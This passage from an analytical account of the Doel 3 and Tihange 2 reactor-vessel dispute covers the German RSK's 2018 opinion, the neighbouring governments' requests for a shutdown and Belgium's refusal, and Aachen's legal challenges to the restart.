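The economics ministry was already funding three linked projects on the problem at German university institutes. The projects combined tests with models of how damage builds up in the metal between cracks. The RSK's delegation invited the Belgians to join, and FANC confirmed after the February meeting that Belgian institutions would contribute. The two sides had not settled the details when the RSK adopted its opinion in May.

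This exchange was more equal than the earlier rounds of questions. MPA had already helped the Belgian side by tracing surviving pieces of KS02, the flaked German forging. A 2019 paper, *Evaluation of the Crack Interaction and Failure Behavior of Components*, applied damage models of the kind used in the German projects to crack fields like those in Doel 3 and Tihange 2.

Bel V's separate project with IRSN and the French atomic energy commission, CEA, came closer to the test the RSK wanted. It used cross-shaped samples of VB395, which a machine can bend in two directions at once. Tankoua, Jacquemoud and colleagues (2025) presented the work in *Investigation of the biaxial fracture toughness on cruciform specimens containing hydrogen flakes* at a conference in Toronto in August 2025, more than two years after both reactors had closed. They made a crack in the surface of each large sample, amid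 several tilted flakes, so that the break would start in a crack field.

### The dispute over the 2018 opinion

The RSK wrote that the exchange had resolved most of its questions, but that it was still unclear whether experiments sufficiently supported the methods for crack fields. The ministry had asked only whether the demonstration that the vessels would hold was sound, so the RSK did not call the reactors safe or unsafe.

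On 9 July 2018 the *Aachener Nachrichten*, a newspaper in the German border region nearest Tihange, reported the opinion under a headline that called Belgium's reactors safe. A senior ministry official told the paper that nothing could now justify calls for closure. Dieter Majer, a former head of department at the ministry, objected the next day that the opinion could not prove the plants safe enough to operate. Gerrit Niehaus, the head of nuclear supervision in Baden-Württemberg, said he expected more from such a panel than working through the studies it was given. On 18 July the RSK's chairman, Rudolf Wieland, said that neither he nor the commission had commented on whether continued operation was acceptable. Members of parliament from the left-wing party Die Linke recounted these events in questions printed with the federal government's reply, *Stellungnahmen der Reaktorsicherheitskommission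 und des Bundesministeriums für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2018).

The ministry, by then renamed BMU, had contributed to the confusion. Its press release *Exchange with Belgium helps resolve outstanding issues on Doel und Tihange* (2018) acknowledged that one aspect needed more study, but described the question about crack fields as answered and said that further experiments could make the results more robust. The RSK had written that this question remained open, and it still wanted further proof.

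The Greens put 30 questions to the government about what the opinion meant. The government replied in *Sicherheitsbewertung der belgischen Atomkraftwerke Tihange 2 und Doel 3 durch die Reaktorsicherheits-Kommission* (Bundesregierung, 2018). It declined to say whether the reactors could run safely, on the grounds that only FANC had all the documents needed to judge that. It also said the Belgian documents did not clearly show the cracked vessels to be as safe as flawless ones, because they contained no such comparison. The government had adopted the RSK's opinion as its own but had no document setting out a position on INRAG's criticism.

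INRAG (2018) had also worked from the published reports. It quoted Bel V's finding that the flaws seen in 2014 had a "substantially increased structural significance" compared with those of 2012. Bel V had nevertheless supported the restart, so critics and reviewers could cite the same sentence to support opposite conclusions.

Twelve campaigners, among them the spokesman of the anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt, attacked the opinion in an open letter to the environment minister and three state premiers. In .ausgestrahlt's *Belgische Rissereaktoren bleiben brandgefährlich*, they argued that the RSK had only checked papers FANC had supplied, and that a plausibility check does not prove safety. They were right about that, and the government's own answers support them. They also claimed that any open question about a pressure vessel must lead to a negative verdict. That rule would be workable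 for a regulator with full access, but a foreign panel applying it would have to count every document it had not seen as evidence against the plant.

The letter was less convincing on the origin of the flaws. It cited a calculation by René Boonen of KU Leuven that the steel could not have held enough hydrogen during manufacture to form so many flakes. It also took the higher count of 2014 as a sign of growth, though the change of inspection method explains the increase. The RSK also noted that the flaws had the same distribution in the rings as the streaks.

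The campaigners also complained of conflicts of interest. Two employees of Framatome, which made fuel for Belgian reactors at its factory in Lingen, sat on the RSK's materials committee and attended its discussion of the draft in April 2018. The German government saw no sign of bias, pointing out that Framatome staff were not in the group that wrote the draft and were absent when the full RSK adopted it unanimously. Yet by the government's own figures, exports to Doel and Tihange equalled 28% of the factory's output in 2016, up from 2–7% in earlier years. Framatome had a clear interest in keeping the reactors open, and its employees could have stayed out of the committee's discussion as well.

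### What a broader review could have added

The campaigners wanted independent scientists to redo the German assessment. Different experts would have removed the suspicion of bias, but they would have read the same documents. As far as the government knew, the RSK had never visited either plant. It had some success in finding contradictions, comparing assumptions with German experiments and asking for missing calculations, but it could not check the ultrasonic qualification for itself because it did not have the detailed report.

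A foreign institute can learn more by doing its own tests. *Mechanical properties of a forged ferritic steel vessel shell containing hydrogen flakes* describes the programme IRSN ran on VB395, independently of Electrabel. Areva supplied one block full of flakes and one without, and IRSN tested both to see whether flakes are a sign of weaker steel. Such tests do not depend on the operator's figures, but they still use a substitute for the vessel steel. When German experts asked in January 2016 how anyone had checked the formula for brittleness, the Belgian side replied that a real check would require steel cut from the vessels.

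## Asking another state to stop: the three governments and Belgium's refusal

Only a government could ask Belgium to act on the RSK's finding that the proof was incomplete. In April 2016 Germany asked Belgium to take both reactors off the grid until the open questions were settled. Luxembourg's government backed the request two days later, but the Dutch government declined to join it. Parliaments and cities in the region wanted much more, in some cases the permanent closure of every reactor at Doel and Tihange. Politicians and newspapers often confused these different demands.

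| Who | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg's parliament | 19 January 2016 | Told its government to keep pressing for immediate closure of the two reactors and rapid closure of both sites |
| German government | 20 April 2016 | Asked Belgium to take the two reactors offline temporarily |
| Luxembourg's government | 22 April 2016 | Announced that it supported the German request |
| Dutch government | 17 May 2016 | Declined to join the request |
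| Dutch parliament | 7 June 2016 | Told its government to ask Belgium to close Doel and Tihange |
| Dutch parliament | May 2017 | Told its government to urge Belgium to close Tihange |

### Germany: a request but not a demand

Barbara Hendricks, Germany's environment minister, travelled to Brussels on 1 February 2016 to meet Jan Jambon, Belgium's interior minister, and Marie-Christine Marghem, its energy and environment minister. She wanted to convey the worries of Germans in the border region, according to BMUB's *Hendricks to speak with Belgian deputy prime minister about Doel and Tihange* (2016). She also pressed for answers to the 15 questions Germany had given FANC in January. BMUB (2016) told the Bundestag's environment committee that Jambon had promised the answers as soon as possible.

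The ministry's chronology mentions no request for a shutdown at this meeting. The ministers agreed to make their cooperation on nuclear safety permanent through a treaty. Hendricks also argued that any state extending the life of an old reactor should have to assess the environmental effects across its borders, which applied more to Belgium's oldest reactors than to Doel 3 and Tihange 2. "For now I am reassured. We will see," she said afterwards, according to the news report *Germany reassured "for now" over Belgian nuclear plants* (2016).

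Eleven weeks later she was no longer reassured, because the RSK could not confirm the safety margins for accidents. On 20 April she announced that she had asked Belgium to take both reactors off the grid. DW's *Germany requests Belgian reactor shutdowns* (2016) called this an official request and reported that she was in China at the time. Her state secretary, Jochen Flasbarth, had telephoned Jambon to make the request.

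Cloosters, the senior official at her ministry, later stressed that "deliberately there was no demand for a shutdown". A rough legal analysis had found no basis for one, and the ministry thought diplomacy was the better approach in any case.

Hendricks gave two reasons for a halt in BMUB's *Nuclear safety experts advocate further tests on Tihange 2 and Doel 3* (2016). It would be a sensible precaution while the margins remained unconfirmed, and it would show that Belgium took its neighbours' concerns seriously. The second reason was unrelated to the steel and made the request easier to dismiss as politics. The RSK had not called for a shutdown, so Hendricks could not present the halt as her experts' finding. She decided to ask for one herself, which was legitimate, since ministers rather than engineers have to decide how much unconfirmed risk a population should bear.

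Hendricks also left the end of the halt unclear. She wanted the reactors offline "at least until further tests have been carried out", but did not specify the tests, set a date or say who would judge the results. FANC thought it already had enough evidence. A halt lasting until the RSK's final opinion in 2018 would have taken up 25 months of the roughly six and a half years the reactors had left, with one question still open at the end. Belgium might have answered faster with both reactors idle, but it had reason to doubt that the halt would be short.

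### Luxembourg: a parliament ahead of its government

On 18 January 2016 Camille Gira, Luxembourg's state secretary for sustainable development, took a delegation of members of parliament and civil society representatives to meet Jambon and Marghem. The next day parliament adopted a motion that Marco Schank had tabled on behalf of every parliamentary group. The motion calls the Belgian answers unsatisfactory, especially on the safety of the vessels, and states that both reactors should close immediately and permanently.

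The government asked for less, deciding in cabinet on 22 April to support Germany's request for a temporary closure pending new safety investigations. It announced this in a press release. The Luxembourg Ministry of Health's *Resolution endorsed by Dutch Parliament* (2017), a letter to the Dutch nuclear regulator, adds that the government took no other concrete steps to follow up the request and did no legal analysis.

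The letter also shows that the position owed little to Luxembourg's own experts. They had attended FANC's workshop in January and found the studies comprehensible. They noticed disagreement about the remaining safety margins, but no weaknesses serious enough to cast doubt on the Belgian position. Since Luxembourg had few specialists and Germany had announced further analysis, the experts' department preferred to wait. German and Luxembourg officials then shared their technical assessments, but the Luxembourg government never asked its experts for an opinion on them.

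Luxembourg relied on Germany's reviewers, which is reasonable for a small state without reactors, so its support added political weight to the German request but no second technical judgement.

Luxembourg still opposed Belgian nuclear power more than two years after Doel 3 and Tihange 2 had shut. In March 2025 its prime minister and foreign minister again asked their Belgian counterparts to close high-risk plants, naming Tihange and Doel, according to the Luxembourg government (2025). The ministers were carrying out a coalition pledge to seek the closure of such plants in Belgium and France. The Chambre des Députés' *Motion relative aux nouvelles orientations du gouvernement belge* quotes that pledge. Because the 2025 request was for permanent closure, it is weak evidence of what the government wanted in 2016.

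### The Netherlands: a minister who would not join

On 17 May 2016, Melanie Schultz van Haegen, the Dutch minister for infrastructure and the environment, told the lower house of parliament in a letter that she would not join the German request (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu*, 2016). She wrote that European law makes nuclear safety a national responsibility, and that FANC had the authority and knowledge to judge the reactors, had been open about its methods, and had brought in outside experts. Dutch officials had also asked Germany and Luxembourg whether they had any new information, and they did not.

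Two of her arguments are weaker than they look. In one, she noted that a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency had called FANC's handling of the case a "best practice". But the team visited in December 2013, so its praise covered only the first approval, which an irradiation test undid three months later, and not the 2015 decision.

The lack of new information also did not address Germany's objection that the existing evidence was insufficient. Schultz van Haegen's better argument was that experts at her own regulator, the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ANVS), saw no substantive reason to doubt the safety case. FANC had briefed them in Brussels two days after announcing the restart, and they had attended the January workshop.

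Many members of parliament disagreed with her. In a debate, a speaker for the liberal party D66 argued that the precautionary principle was reason enough to support two neighbours who were asking so insistently (Tweede Kamer, 2016). On 31 May Smaling proposed joining the request to halt the plants at Doel and Tihange (*Motie van het lid Smaling*, 2016). Fokke and Vos (2016) proposed asking Belgium to close them. A week later the chamber voted 78 to 72 for a resolution seeking closure (AFP, *Dutch MPs urge closure of Belgian nuclear plants*, 2016).

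Both motions called on the government to "join" Germany and Luxembourg, but those governments had asked for a temporary halt at only two of the seven reactors at the two sites. Schultz van Haegen pointed this out in her reply of 7 July, a second *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2016). She said she had personally told Jambon about the vote and the public concern behind it, but she did not ask him to stop the reactors.

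Her reply also attributed the dispute to different national standards. German experts were used to German codes, Belgium applied the American ASME code, and FANC considered the extra German tests "nice to know". This explanation was too simple, because the margins the RSK could not confirm were the ASME code's own.

A year later, in May 2017, the chamber adopted *Motie van het lid Wassenberg c.s* (Wassenberg, 2017), a motion on Tihange that again told the government to join Germany and Luxembourg, this time in urging closure of the whole plant. In its letters to both governments, *Resolution endorsed by Dutch Parliament* (2017), ANVS asked exactly what they had requested, how and on what grounds. Cloosters welcomed the Dutch interest and suggested that the three countries' ministries send Belgium a joint letter.

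Schultz van Haegen chose to cooperate with Belgium instead. In September 2017 she concluded in another letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2017), that neither country had asked for all of Tihange to be closed. She promised to call for a shutdown without hesitation if ANVS ever judged one necessary.

She was right about the facts, but parliament's wish was plain, and the mistake about Germany and Luxembourg gave her a way around it. In June she had forwarded the motion to Jambon without making its request on the government's behalf. Her covering letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Informatie over motie Nederlands parlement* (2017), explained that she had no indication that the safety of the Belgian plants was in doubt.

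### Cities and regions

Opposition was strongest near the border. In June 2015, Maastricht's city council called for Tihange to close, and the city later went to court, as did Aachen. The Dutch Limburg councils of Heerlen, Eijsden-Margraten and Gulpen-Wittem opposed the plant unanimously, according to a member's speech in the records of the Tweede Kamer. The mayor of Wiltz, in northern Luxembourg, told a committee of the Chambre des Députés that the town would represent about 30 communes in legal action.

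Officials from the German states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate attended FANC's workshop in January 2016, joined the federal ministry in warning that people near the border did not believe the reactors were safe, and took part in the experts' meeting in April. This gave the states closest to Tihange, unlike the cities, a place in the technical talks.

Belgium's refusal overrode some of its own citizens as well as its neighbours. The city council of Liège, which lies between Tihange and the border, also wanted both reactors closed immediately. It estimated that a major accident would affect at least a million people in the Liège region, according to The Brussels Times' *Motion in Liège favours immediate closure of Tihange 2 and Doel 3*.

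### Belgium's refusal

FANC rejected the German request the same day. It was "surprised to learn" of it, according to *German Minister Urges Belgium To Shut Down Reactors For ‘Further Investigation’*, a report on the website of SONE, a British pro-nuclear group. FANC said that the points German experts had raised in April did not undermine its view and that the reactors met international standards. Its surprise is understandable, since the two sides had discussed further tests two weeks earlier and Hendricks praised Belgium's openness in the same statement that announced her request.

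FANC also warned that it would work with German experts only as long as both sides wanted to cooperate constructively, according to AFP's *Belgium rejects German call for nuclear plants closure* (2016). The RSK could have lost its access to documents and explanations in a public quarrel, but FANC did not carry out the threat.

The Belgian government answered in parliament on 21 April. Johan Van Overtveldt, the finance minister, spoke for Jambon and said there was no reason to take the reactors offline. According to BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, he added that FANC was independent of the government, unlike its German counterpart, and that the government had no reason to doubt FANC's assessment. At almost the same moment, news arrived that Doel 3 had shut down automatically. A fault in a routine turbine test, unrelated to the vessel, had caused the shutdown, and the reactor restarted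 three days later.

Van Overtveldt's comparison was partly fair. The German request came from a politician who headed the federal ministry responsible for nuclear safety, whereas FANC was a separate agency. But the doubts behind the request came from the RSK, which was also independent. FANC's independence was under discussion that month too. Newspapers reported on 25 April that an outside audit of FANC's communication had found the agency sensitive to political pressure. Schultz van Haegen declined to judge an audit that neither Jambon nor FANC had yet studied, and said she had no concrete sign that FANC was failing in its duty to be independent.

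FANC's independence left the neighbours with nobody to persuade by political means. Jambon said that FANC's judgement on safety would guide the decision, and FANC had to decide on technical grounds because a 2014 European directive requires nuclear regulators to keep out undue political influence. The rule is a good one because it protects a regulator from a minister who wants a plant kept open as much as from one who wants it shut. Hendricks could therefore succeed only by changing FANC's technical view, and FANC had already heard every argument in her request from the RSK.

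The Dutch parliament invited FANC to answer questions in 2017. FANC refused on constitutional and sovereignty grounds, according to a further letter to the chamber, the *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (Schultz van Haegen-Maas Geesteranus, 2017). FANC's director had, however, already discussed nuclear safety with foreign politicians that January, in the joint assembly of the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg).

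In July, Jambon (2017) replied to the Dutch motion without mentioning closure. He wrote that FANC would not hesitate to impose binding measures if it found even a possible risk, and that the motion showed a continuing need for "correct and objective information". The motion had indeed misdescribed the German request, but better information could not have resolved every objection, because the RSK wanted new experiments.

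### The part played by electricity

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 made up about 14% of Belgium's generating capacity but supplied a larger share of its electricity, because nuclear plants run most of the time. Belgium's seven reactors generated about 55% of its electricity, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Ageing Belgian reactors continue to cause concern*. The two accounted for a third of the seven reactors' capacity, so when running normally they would have supplied nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

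That made a halt difficult, though not impossible. Belgium had just managed without either reactor for 21 months. The reasons it gave in April 2016 concerned safety, and since the government deferred to FANC, it is hard to tell how much concerns about supply influenced ministers. Closing both sites, as the Dutch and Luxembourg parliaments wanted, would have been a far bigger step, removing more than half of Belgium's electricity.

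The Dutch motions at least addressed how Belgium could replace the lost power. Smaling wanted to offer Belgium help in switching to other sources, and Fokke and Vos wanted faster expansion of the power lines between the two countries. Schultz van Haegen replied that energy policy was primarily for Belgium to decide, but that a recent agreement between the two governments showed Dutch willingness to help. In December 2017 the economics minister, Eric Wiebes, said in *Vragen van de leden Moorlag en Ploumen* (Moorlag, Ploumen and Wiebes, 2017) that better connections would make it easier for imports to replace at least part of the lost output.

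Hendricks's announcement did not offer Belgium replacement power. That power would not have changed FANC's opinion of the reactor vessels, but it would have made the precautionary halt she requested less burdensome for Belgium.

### What the neighbours obtained instead

**Germany** had nuclear safety agreements with almost all its neighbours that ran nuclear plants, but not with Belgium, as the Greens complained in a Bundestag motion. The working group of February 2016 began to address this, and a joint nuclear commission, which first met in 2017, gave Germany a permanent forum. German experts no longer had to wait for FANC to organise an international workshop. The commission arranged the experts' meeting of 2018, which improved the evidence, but FANC still decided what that evidence meant for the reactors, which kept running throughout.

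**The Netherlands** got closer contact between its nuclear regulator, ANVS, and Belgium's, FANC. By July 2016 they had agreed to inspect plants together in both countries, and in December a Labour member told the Tweede Kamer that such inspections had taken place. In late 2017 they signed a cooperation agreement covering information exchange, shared training, attendance at each other's inspections, research, approval of transport containers and coordinated public communication.

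Joint inspections let Dutch inspectors see conditions at a Belgian plant for themselves instead of relying only on documents. But they could not order changes there, and the inspections could reveal little about flakes inside a vessel wall. Coordinated communication could prevent contradictory messages after an incident, but a Maastricht resident who distrusted FANC might also come to distrust a Dutch regulator that coordinated its statements with FANC.

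Van Veldhoven and Mulder (2016) had gone further in their motion, asking for common arrangements with five neighbouring countries on licensing, information about incidents and participation in inspections after unplanned shutdowns. Schultz van Haegen did not list licensing among the subjects for the agreement with FANC, so the agreement offered no way to take part in a future restart decision.

Information about incidents was already reaching the Netherlands quickly. When Doel 1 shut down unexpectedly on 7 April 2016, the operator told ANVS the same night and also informed the Dutch regional emergency services. This followed arrangements that Schultz van Haegen had made with Jambon before the German request. Early notice gives neighbours more time to respond to an accident but does not make one less likely.

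Luxembourg gained little that was new. Its officials had met FANC every year under a 2011 agreement, and they visited Tihange on 6 April 2016, two weeks before their government backed the German request.

The 2014 directive already required regulators to cooperate with their counterparts in states near a nuclear plant, so political pressure does not account for all these arrangements. The dispute probably sped them up and made them more politically prominent, especially between Germany and Belgium, which had no previous agreement.

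Iodine tablets were the one measure the neighbours could take without Belgium. A damaged reactor can release radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer there. Tablets of ordinary iodine, taken in time, fill the gland so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. They do not protect against other radioactive substances.

In September 2017 the authorities in and around Aachen began offering residents free iodine tablets. The Netherlands was preparing to distribute them within 100 km of a reactor, as part of a plan to align its emergency zones with its neighbours'. A member of parliament from Geleen, in Limburg, expected tablets for his children that month. Belgium reportedly planned to use the same radius, which covers almost the whole country. The tablets could reduce the harm from an accident, but reducing the likelihood of one remained entirely up to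 Electrabel and FANC.

### Energy policy or a risk that crossed the border?

Critics of the requests could argue that states opposed to nuclear power were trying to impose their policy on Belgium. Germany had decided to close all its reactors by 2022 and was also calling on France to shut its oldest plant, Fessenheim, on the German border. The Associated Press' *Germany asks Belgium to take 2 nuclear reactors offline* (2016) put the request in that context. Luxembourg's parliament openly opposed nuclear power in its January motion, which calls it old, expensive and impossible to control, and also seeks the closure of three French plants and an end to nuclear power in the whole border region.

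The governments' positions fit this suspicion. Germany and Luxembourg, which opposed nuclear power, supported a halt, while the Dutch government, whose Borssele reactor was due to run until the end of 2033, did not. Expert advice explains part of the pattern, since Germany's RSK had doubts that the Dutch regulator, ANVS, did not share. But it cannot explain Luxembourg's position, because its government asked for a halt even though its experts had found no weakness serious enough to justify one.

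The critics have a weaker case against Germany. If it had simply wanted to export its nuclear phase-out, it would have had little reason to single out two of Belgium's seven reactors or to ask for only a temporary halt. Hendricks had also said in February that she was reassured, and she changed her position only after the RSK's assessment. Politics did play a part, as Cloosters admitted when he wrote that public concern around Aachen "obviously also has political implications". But the request closely followed the technical doubts, and Germany was still running its own reactors.

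A government's motive for raising a doubt does not affect whether the doubt is correct. The RSK's question about closely spaced flakes would have deserved an answer even if every German minister had wanted Belgium to give up nuclear power. Motive mainly affected trust, because it gave Belgium reason to suspect that answering one question would only lead to another.

The neighbours replied that they shared the danger. The member from Geleen told the Dutch minister that she would be right to call nuclear safety a national matter if the effects of a disaster stopped at the Belgian border. Luxembourg's motion describes a severe accident nearby as a possible threat to the country's existence. The governments' emergency plans support the claim of shared danger, because they include iodine tablets for people whom an accident could reach.

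That is a strong argument for giving neighbours the evidence and taking their questions seriously. It is not enough to justify a shutdown, because it applies to every reactor near a border, including Borssele, which is close to Belgium. A state that wants a reactor stopped also needs a reason specific to that reactor. Germany had one in the RSK's open questions, and Luxembourg relied on Germany's. The Dutch motion of 2017 cited frequent shutdowns at Tihange and criticism of the plant's safety policy by FANC's own director. That criticism was serious, but it concerned how Electrabel ran the site, not the flaws in the vessels.

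## Legal routes against a restart in another country

Belgium could refuse a political request without giving a legal reason. A neighbour could force it to halt the reactors only if Belgium had broken a rule and a court was willing to act on the breach. Germany's environment ministry had found no such breach, and none of the three governments sued. The main lawsuits came from the Städteregion Aachen, a regional authority covering the city of Aachen and nine nearby towns.

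None of the routes automatically kept the reactor shut while a challenge was pending. Objectors had to win their case or persuade a judge to order an interim halt, and in the meantime Tihange 2 kept running towards its 2023 closing date.

| Route | Who could use it | Could it halt the reactor in the meantime? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | States | No | The convention has no court |
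| Euratom safety directive | European Commission or an EU state | Only by court order | No case |
| Duty to prevent harm across borders | States | Only by court order | No case |
| Espoo Convention and EU assessment rules | Affected states and the public | Only by court order | No assessment before the restart |
| Aarhus Convention | The public, including foreigners | Only by court order | A German politician obtained documents |
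| Belgian Council of State | Anyone with a direct interest | Only on a separate request | Aachen sued in February 2016; the reactor kept running |
| Brussels court of first instance | Anyone claiming a breach of their rights | Only by court order | The plaintiffs lost in September 2020 |
| German export controls | German government | No | Fuel exports continued |

### What the treaties required of Belgium

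Belgium and its three neighbours all belong to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Article 6, the provision most relevant to this dispute, requires a state to review its existing plants and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it should shut the plant as soon as practically possible, though it may consider its energy supply when setting the date.

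Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety says that a state should plan to shut down a nuclear plant if it cannot make the necessary safety improvements. A neighbour could have argued that this covered Doel 3 and Tihange 2, because nobody could repair or replace their reactor vessels. But the convention leaves each state to judge its own plants, and FANC, the Belgian nuclear regulator, had judged these two safe. Under the convention, states that disagree can only question each other at review meetings and consult.

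EU law is easier to enforce. Under the Euratom nuclear safety directive of 2009, amended in 2014, each state must have an independent regulator, hold operators responsible for safety and make its regulator cooperate with those of nearby states. If a government breaks these duties, the European Commission or another member state can take it to the EU Court of Justice. Aachen tried to interest the Commission, according to *Legal action against the continued operation of the Tihange 2 nuclear reactor*, a summary by Heuking, the region's German law firm. A case would have been hard to win because FANC had reviewed the evidence and answered its neighbours' questions, and the directive does not specify how much experimental proof a reactor vessel needs.

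On 20 April 2016, the day Germany announced its request for a temporary shutdown, the Dutch parliament asked its government for a legal analysis of the German request. The minister, Schultz van Haegen, gave one in her 17 May letter to the Tweede Kamer. The analysis is one paragraph long and relies only on Euratom law, which makes nuclear safety a national responsibility. She cited a 2007 statement by EU governments, recalled in the 2014 directive, that only operators and national authorities decide on safety measures and the supervision of plants.

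This shows that Belgium had the power to decide, but a state with sole authority over a plant may still have to inform or consult people across the border. The Dutch analysis leaves out the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaties on environmental assessment and public participation, and the general duty to prevent harm. The omission hardly affected the minister's own choice, since joining a political request needs no legal basis, but it left members of parliament without an answer on whether Belgium had broken any rule.

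Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, imposes a general duty on each state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in another. This is a duty of diligence, so a state can meet it and still have an accident. FANC's long review, with its outside experts, would have been good evidence of diligence even if some of its conclusions were wrong.

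International courts have also been reluctant to stop a plant while a case is pending. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to prevent the start-up of a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield in England. The tribunal refused and told the two governments to exchange information. In 2006 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute to a tribunal outside the EU. The same year, the International Court of Justice rejected Argentina's request to halt construction of pulp mills in Uruguay. It found in 2010 that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly, but it did not order a closure.

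### Aachen's case before the Council of State

On 5 February 2016 the Städteregion asked the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, to annul FANC's approval for Tihange 2. The defendants were the Belgian state and FANC, and Electrabel intervened on their side. Electrabel's *Mémoire en intervention* (2016), a pleading of more than 100 pages, sets out the arguments on both sides, though Aachen's are summarised by an opponent. Aachen applied for annulment, and such an application does not suspend the decision. To have a decision suspended, an applicant must make a separate request and show urgency.

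The defendants first argued that Aachen had missed the 60-day deadline. Aachen argued that the deadline ran from the day it learned of the decision, because FANC had neither published the decision nor notified the region. It relied on a resolution by its political groups dated 7 December 2015, which would have made 5 February the last possible day. The defendants replied that the resolution described the approval as known "a few days earlier", and that knowledge on 6 December was enough to make the application late. The local *Aachener Nachrichten* had reported the approval on 17 November, and it is unlikely that a region worried enough to sue missed the news for three weeks.

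They also disputed Aachen's right to sue. The region said that it lies 60 km from Tihange, that a severe accident would damage its property and its ability to function, and that German law makes it responsible for disaster protection. Electrabel replied that a public authority cannot fall ill from radiation and that disaster planning was its job anyway. The company cited a 2004 ruling in which the Council turned away two French towns that opposed a shopping centre across the border in Mouscron, and a 2008 ruling in which it turned away a Brussels municipality that feared plane crashes after a change of flight routes.

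The shopping-centre ruling is a poor match for Aachen's case because the French towns were not traders and had no customers to lose, whereas fallout could land on Aachen's own buildings. The flight-route ruling is closer because the Council held that a municipality's fear of accidents was no different from the general public's. Neither objection depended on Aachen being German, so a Belgian town near the plant could have faced the same objections.

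Aachen's first argument was that FANC had based its decision on reports in English, which is not an official language in Belgium. The argument had some support in precedent, since the Council had once found a decision unlawful because it gave its reasons in English extracts from a European agency. Electrabel answered that FANC's decision was a letter to the company in French, which included a translation of the relevant passage of the final report. The report also had a German summary. Even if Aachen won on this point, FANC could correct the language with retroactive effect, so the reactor would not necessarily have to stop.

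Belgian law reserves the licensing of nuclear power plants to the King, which in practice means the government. Aachen argued that Tihange 2 had lost its proof of conformity because its flaws were so serious, and that the government therefore had to confirm the licence again by royal decree. Aachen cited official statements from 2012 and 2013 that the government would decide on the restart.

Electrabel replied that those rules apply to new plants. It had held an open-ended licence for Tihange 2 since August 1980, and no authority had suspended that licence. The company had stopped the reactor on its own initiative. In its view, FANC had approved the restart as part of ordinary supervision under Article 23 of the Belgian radiation protection regulation. That article requires the operator's internal safety department to check the company's proposals, and FANC or Bel V to check the department's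 decisions.

The classification determined who had a say:

| | New plant | Restart of Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government, by royal decree | FANC |
| Public inquiry in the host municipality | Required | Not required |
| Consultation of the province | Required | Not required |
| Opinion of the European Commission | Sought where applicable | Not required |
| Confirmation before operation | Second royal decree | Not required |

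Electrabel's reading fits the wording of the law, which refers to confirming a licence before a plant begins to operate. Oddly, this reading also means that stopping the reactor voluntarily in 2014, though good safety practice, helped to keep the restart out of the licensing procedure. If the government had suspended the licence, Aachen would have had a better argument that only the government could restore it.

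FANC did little to clarify the legal position at the time. It confirmed in a letter of 28 January 2016, ten weeks after the decision, that it had acted under Article 23. Electrabel had asked for the letter because an environmental group, Nucléaire Stop Kernenergie, was challenging the legal basis in another court. That court's order of 9 March did not stop the reactor, and the group accepted the order. Electrabel cited it to the Council of State to support its position.

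Aachen questioned the care FANC had taken, because the steps in a timetable it pieced together from FANC's press releases seemed to be in the wrong order. FANC had finished its final report only a day after Oak Ridge's and four days before AIB-Vinçotte's. The defendants said that FANC already knew the findings from regular contact with both, and that it had read AIB-Vinçotte's final report on Tihange 2 before taking its decision on 17 November. This is plausible, but an outsider could not have checked it from the published record.

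The Belgian constitution protects the right to a healthy environment. The courts derive from this right a "standstill" rule, which forbids authorities to lower the level of protection significantly without a reason of public interest. Aachen compared a running reactor with one that was shut down and concluded that the restart had lowered protection. Electrabel replied that the comparison should be with the regulations and the 1980 licence, which assume a running plant. Electrabel has the better argument, because on Aachen's view every restart after refuelling would need a special justification.

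Aachen also invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that FANC should have waited to approve the restart until it knew why radiation had made VB395 so brittle. The defendants answered that the principle requires an authority to assess an uncertain risk, not to prove that there is none, and that judges should intervene only if the assessment is manifestly wrong. Aachen had little chance under that test, because FANC had considered the unexplained brittleness and required a formula that allowed for it.

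Electrabel overstated its case, however. It told the Council that all but one of the experts agreed that Tihange 2 could restart "without risk". But Bel V, which supported the restart, had described the brittleness as a concern not entirely resolved. Electrabel also warned that keeping Tihange 2 shut would take 2,014 megawatts off the grid, roughly the capacity of Tihange 2 and Doel 3 together. Belgium had already got through the winter of 2014–15 without either reactor.

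Even a successful challenge might not have stopped the reactor, because the Council of State can keep a decision in force after annulling it. Electrabel signalled that asking for this would be reasonable given the risk of power cuts, at least if the decision's only fault was one of language.

### The second lawsuit and the report from Vienna

By May 2016 Aachen was preparing another case. The environment ministries in Berlin and Düsseldorf assumed that German plaintiffs would fail in Belgium, according to Heuking's *Nuclear Power Plant Tihange 2 in Belgium* (2016). Helmut Etschenberg, head of the Städteregion, was not satisfied and ordered a thorough legal review.

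The region filed the new case in the Brussels court of first instance in December 2016, while the first was still pending. Heuking's *City Region Aachen and its partners file second lawsuit against Tihange* (2016) reports that the Dutch city of Maastricht, the Luxembourg town of Wiltz, local companies and politicians from all parties joined the suit. They sued the Belgian state, FANC and Electrabel, and asked for Tihange 2 to be shut down at least until all doubts about its safety were resolved. Electrabel had argued in the first case that a regional authority has no home or private life for human rights law to protect. The politicians had both, so this group was harder to dismiss for lack of a personal interest.

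To show what was at stake, the Städteregion had commissioned a study from the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna. In *Mögliche radiologische Auswirkungen eines Versagens des Reaktordruckbehälters des KKW Tihange 2*, Arnold, Gufler and colleagues assumed that the reactor pressure vessel fails and worked out what radiological effects could follow. They did not estimate how likely a failure was.

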